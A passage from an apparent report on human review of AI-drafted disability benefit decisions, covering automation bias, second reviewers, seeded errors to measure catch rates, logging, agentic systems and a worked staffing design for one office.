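A limit on cases per hour protects the time that other review designs need, but it means hiring more staff or accepting a longer queue. The evidence that slower work reduces automation bias is weaker than one might expect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, found that in about 7% of cases, wrong advice led people into errors they would probably have avoided without it. The experiment didn't show that time pressure made these errors more frequent, perhaps because the sample was too small, but time pressure seemed to make them more severe. A limit still makes sense where officials plainly can't read the file in the time allowed.

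Random checks let officials review rejected or unflagged cases they would otherwise never see, but finding no mistakes in a sample doesn't rule out many mistakes overall. If a senior official rereads 300 unflagged claims and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 100 mistakes in 10,000 claims. Rereading those 300 claims takes 300 hours at an hour per file.

### A second person or a second model

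A second reviewer can catch errors the first missed through tiredness or inexperience, but can also introduce new ones. Suppose each reviewer catches 30% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct decisions, their mistakes are independent, and either can change a decision alone. Together they catch 51% of the errors (1 − 0.7²) but wrongly change about 2% of the correct decisions. If 400 of 10,000 decisions are wrong to begin with, 387 are wrong after two reviewers, compared with 376 after one, and the office has paid for twice as much reading.

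The benefit of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. If they reread the disputed page together, they can often reject a mistaken change before it takes effect. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's conclusion, because two people who anchor on the same draft tend to make the same mistakes.

A second model can check far more drafts than a person can. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, models caught almost every planted mistake, but they were always given the evidence. A checking model therefore needs the original file as well as the first model's summary.

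The larger problem was false alarms, which rose on average from 39% of correct recommendations to 60% when the assistant described its own checks in detail. The model that raised the most false alarms was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so an office couldn't use its confidence to filter them out. Labelling the evidence cut the false alarm rate by up to 32 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues also suggest hiding the assistant's account from the checker.

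They calculate that the detailed account was worth including only if a missed error was at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. But half of their recommendations were wrong. In an office where only 4% of drafts are wrong, the same rates of missed errors and false alarms would raise that threshold to about 360 times, because there are far more correct drafts to reject by mistake. A second model may still be useful for choosing which drafts an official reads first, as long as it can't change or approve decisions.

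### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose an office tries one of these designs and officials change 2.16% of 10,000 outputs. This could describe two very different reviewers.

| | Catches every error | Misses most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the model's outputs | 216 | 400 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 216 | 120 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes | 0 | 96 |
| Override rate | 2.16% | 2.16% |
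| Errors after review | 0 | 376 |

A high override rate can be just as misleading, because it can look like healthy scepticism when people are mostly overriding correct advice. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received AI advice that was right 75% of the time, and they overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Their catch rate was therefore about 39% (9.7 ÷ 25), and their false override rate was about 28% (20.8 ÷ 75). If each question had two possible answers, they were right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

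### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

To calculate a catch rate, an office has to know which outputs are wrong. It can place seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong output, among the real cases. For example, it can take a settled claim, remove one important sentence from the model's summary and change the recommendation to match. The official who receives the case shouldn't be able to tell it from the others, and the software has to stop the resulting letter from going out.

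If officials catch 30 of 100 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 30%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) = 0.09

or about 9 percentage points either way. This clearly rules out the reviewer who catches everything. It would take 400 seeded errors to halve the margin. With only 10 per official, the margin is about 28 points, so the results are much better for judging the office's procedure than for ranking its staff.

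The office can also estimate how many real errors the model makes. A senior official rereads the 216 cases that officials changed and finds that 120 changes were right and 96 were wrong. If officials catch 30% of errors, the model made about 400 (120 ÷ 0.3), and officials missed about 280. Adding the 96 wrong changes gives 376 errors after review. Because the catch rate has a margin of error, the true number could be from about 280 to 550, a wide range but still far more informative than the 2.16% figure.

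The estimate holds only if seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Obvious typing mistakes would make the catch rate look too high, so the office should copy the kinds of mistakes that appeals and random checks have found, including omissions. Planting too many errors would make officials unusually suspicious, but planting 100 in 10,000 outputs raises the share of wrong outputs only from 4% to about 5%. Because a secret programme could damage staff's trust in managers, the office should tell them that it plants errors, but not which cases contain them.

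Researchers already use planted errors in experiments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) put mistakes into three of five AI-assisted writing tasks and recorded missed errors and needless corrections. Participants generally judged the tasks with mistakes less accurately than those without. An office shouldn't assume that its own reviewers would catch errors at the same rate as participants in a study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. The effect was weak or absent where experts did tasks from their own jobs, so results from paid volunteers may overstate the bias among experienced officials.

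### Oversight above the single case

An official who reviews one claim can correct that claim but usually can't change the prompt, the model or the daily target. Somebody also has to watch for patterns. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a record of many decisions may establish that a reviewer is biased, which a single decision can't do. They also warn that efforts to reduce automation bias could go too far and leave reviewers biased against AI outputs.

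A useful log contains, for each case, the prompt, the documents the model received, the model's version, the output the official saw and every later change. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether errors rose because the supplier updated the model or because a new group of claimants applied. Logs cost little to store, but they contain medical and financial details, so the office needs rules on who can read them and when to delete them.

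Caputo wants to add such information to the official record that courts examine. His "Model and System Dossier" would document a system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update that effectively changed the rule the system applies would require a new public procedure. Courts would give more weight to an agency's judgment if the agency had audited its AI against set standards. These are proposals, not current American law, and rewarding audits could backfire if agencies chose easy ones.

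An office should publish its error rates before and after review, with the number of cases used to calculate them. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell a measured 2% from a guess. Separate figures for different groups would show whether review helps some applicants more than others, although small offices may have too few cases for reliable comparisons.

Before an agency starts using a model, it should also name officials who can override or suspend the model, as the attorney Arthur Sidney argues in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*. Those officials can use this power freely only if the office can keep working without the model. If the office has cut staff because the model works faster, suspending the model stops payments to people who need them, and the officials will hesitate to do it.

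Appeals provide another check, especially if the official deciding them hasn't seen the model's output. That official reads the file and the claimant's arguments before comparing their own conclusion with the original decision. This takes longer than starting from a summary. The office also learns about its first decision-makers' errors, but only in cases that are appealed. Someone who gives up after a wrong refusal, or gets a payment by mistake, will rarely appear in the figures, so the office still needs random checks.

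### When software carries out several steps

An agentic system might collect records, calculate a benefit, write the letter and start the payment. If it takes 12 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 12 are right is about 89% (0.99¹²). By the time an official reviews the letter, the agent may already have changed a database or requested a payment.

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies about how they oversee digital projects. Data protection, security and accessibility specialists typically approved a project at set moments, such as when it began to use new data. After approval, people generally didn't treat oversight as a continuing task. Some project teams reduced their plans to avoid difficult negotiations with the specialists.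 The six officials all came from one country and were recruited through a course that Schmitz coordinated, so they can't represent public administration as a whole. Still, one-off approval is a poor match for software that makes many small choices every day.

Schmitz and colleagues would therefore give more of the oversight to the departments that use an agent, with some central coordination. They want separate tools for technical staff and caseworkers, because a caseworker can judge whether an income figure is plausible but may not understand an error code. They would design the caseworkers' screens with caseworkers. They would also plan for old systems that don't record every step, with a person taking over where automatic monitoring fails. All this would mean more work for officials who, according to the interviews, already had heavy workloads and often little digital training.

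A log of an agent's work has to cover each step as well as the result. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this "decision–action lineage", a record that runs from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The office should also make the agent stop before steps that are hard to reverse. An official can easily discard a draft letter, but if the agent stops a payment, the claimant may miss the rent before anyone restores the payment.

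Published results on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare AI systems, offer agencies limited help. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks that tested agents on realistic, connected public-sector tasks and reported both cost and fairness. None met all the criteria. Only 1.9% reported fairness, and 20.7% reported cost. The model's labels agreed poorly with the researchers' on whether a benchmark tested connected tasks. But the model labelled benchmarks as meeting that criterion more often than the researchers did, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain why none passed.

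A high score can therefore show that an agent is good at separate tasks without showing that it can handle a whole benefit claim. Rystrøm and colleagues advise agencies to treat a missing measure as a limit on what they can conclude from the benchmark. An agency can learn more by running the agent on its own closed cases and recording the step where each failure began.

### One benefits office, from prompt to appeal

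In the office described earlier, ten officials working without a model spend a combined 60 hours a day deciding 40 disability claims. The design below uses a language model but keeps the full reading. All the times and rates are assumptions that a real office would have to test.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Caseworkers and a policy official write the question and test it on closed claims, and a named manager approves it | Before launch and after each change |
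| First view | An official reads the file and notes a provisional outcome, with reasons and page numbers | 63 minutes |
| Comparison | The official opens the model's assessment, which links each fact to a page, and gives a reason for agreeing or disagreeing | 4 minutes |
| Second reader | If the official and the model disagree, a colleague reads the file without seeing either view, and the two officials settle the outcome | 60 minutes, for about 10% of claims |
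| Letter | The model turns the official's final reasons into a letter, which the official checks and signs | 3 minutes |
| Appeal | An official under a different manager decides from the file and the claimant's arguments | 90 minutes |

In the warehouse worker's case, the official would note the page where the second doctor writes that the worker can't sit for more than twenty minutes. The model's assessment omits this and recommends refusal, so a colleague would also read the file. The letter would then give reasons that an official had written down before the model drafted anything.

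The office can decide 44 claims a day this way in the 60 hours available. The ordinary work takes about 51 hours and the second readings about 4. Two random rereadings, drawn from grants as well as refusals, take 2 hours, and one claim with a seeded error takes just over 1. This leaves roughly an hour for discussing mistakes.

An appeals officer and an analyst support the ten officials. If the office refuses 30% of claims and a fifth of those claimants appeal, one appeals officer can handle the work in about four hours a day. The analyst keeps the logs, plants the errors and publishes the results. Without a model, the office would still have needed everyone except the analyst, and output per person would have been 3.64 claims a day, compared with 3.67 with the model. If five similar offices shared the analyst, output per person would be about 8% higher than without a model. Most of the benefit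 would have to come from better decisions, which the office shouldn't assume before testing for them.

The manager suspends the model if officials catch fewer than 60 of 100 seeded errors, or if rereadings show that final decisions are worse than those made before the launch. At one seeded error a day, reaching 100 takes about five months, so the office should plant more in the first weeks. After a supplier's update, the analyst reruns the closed claims before officials see any new output. If the manager suspends the model, officials can go back to deciding 40 claims a day because they have kept reading files and forming their own views.

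The office could save much more time by reading only proposed refusals in full. If tests showed that 30 minutes was enough for each of the 31 or so daily grants, officials would gain about 20 hours a day. But they would know the model's proposal before they started reading, so they would lose some protection against anchoring. The trade-off may be reasonable, because a wrong grant usually costs the public money, whereas a wrong refusal can leave someone without an income. The office would also have to count an award at too low a rate as a partial refusal, or claimants who should receive more would get the shorter check.
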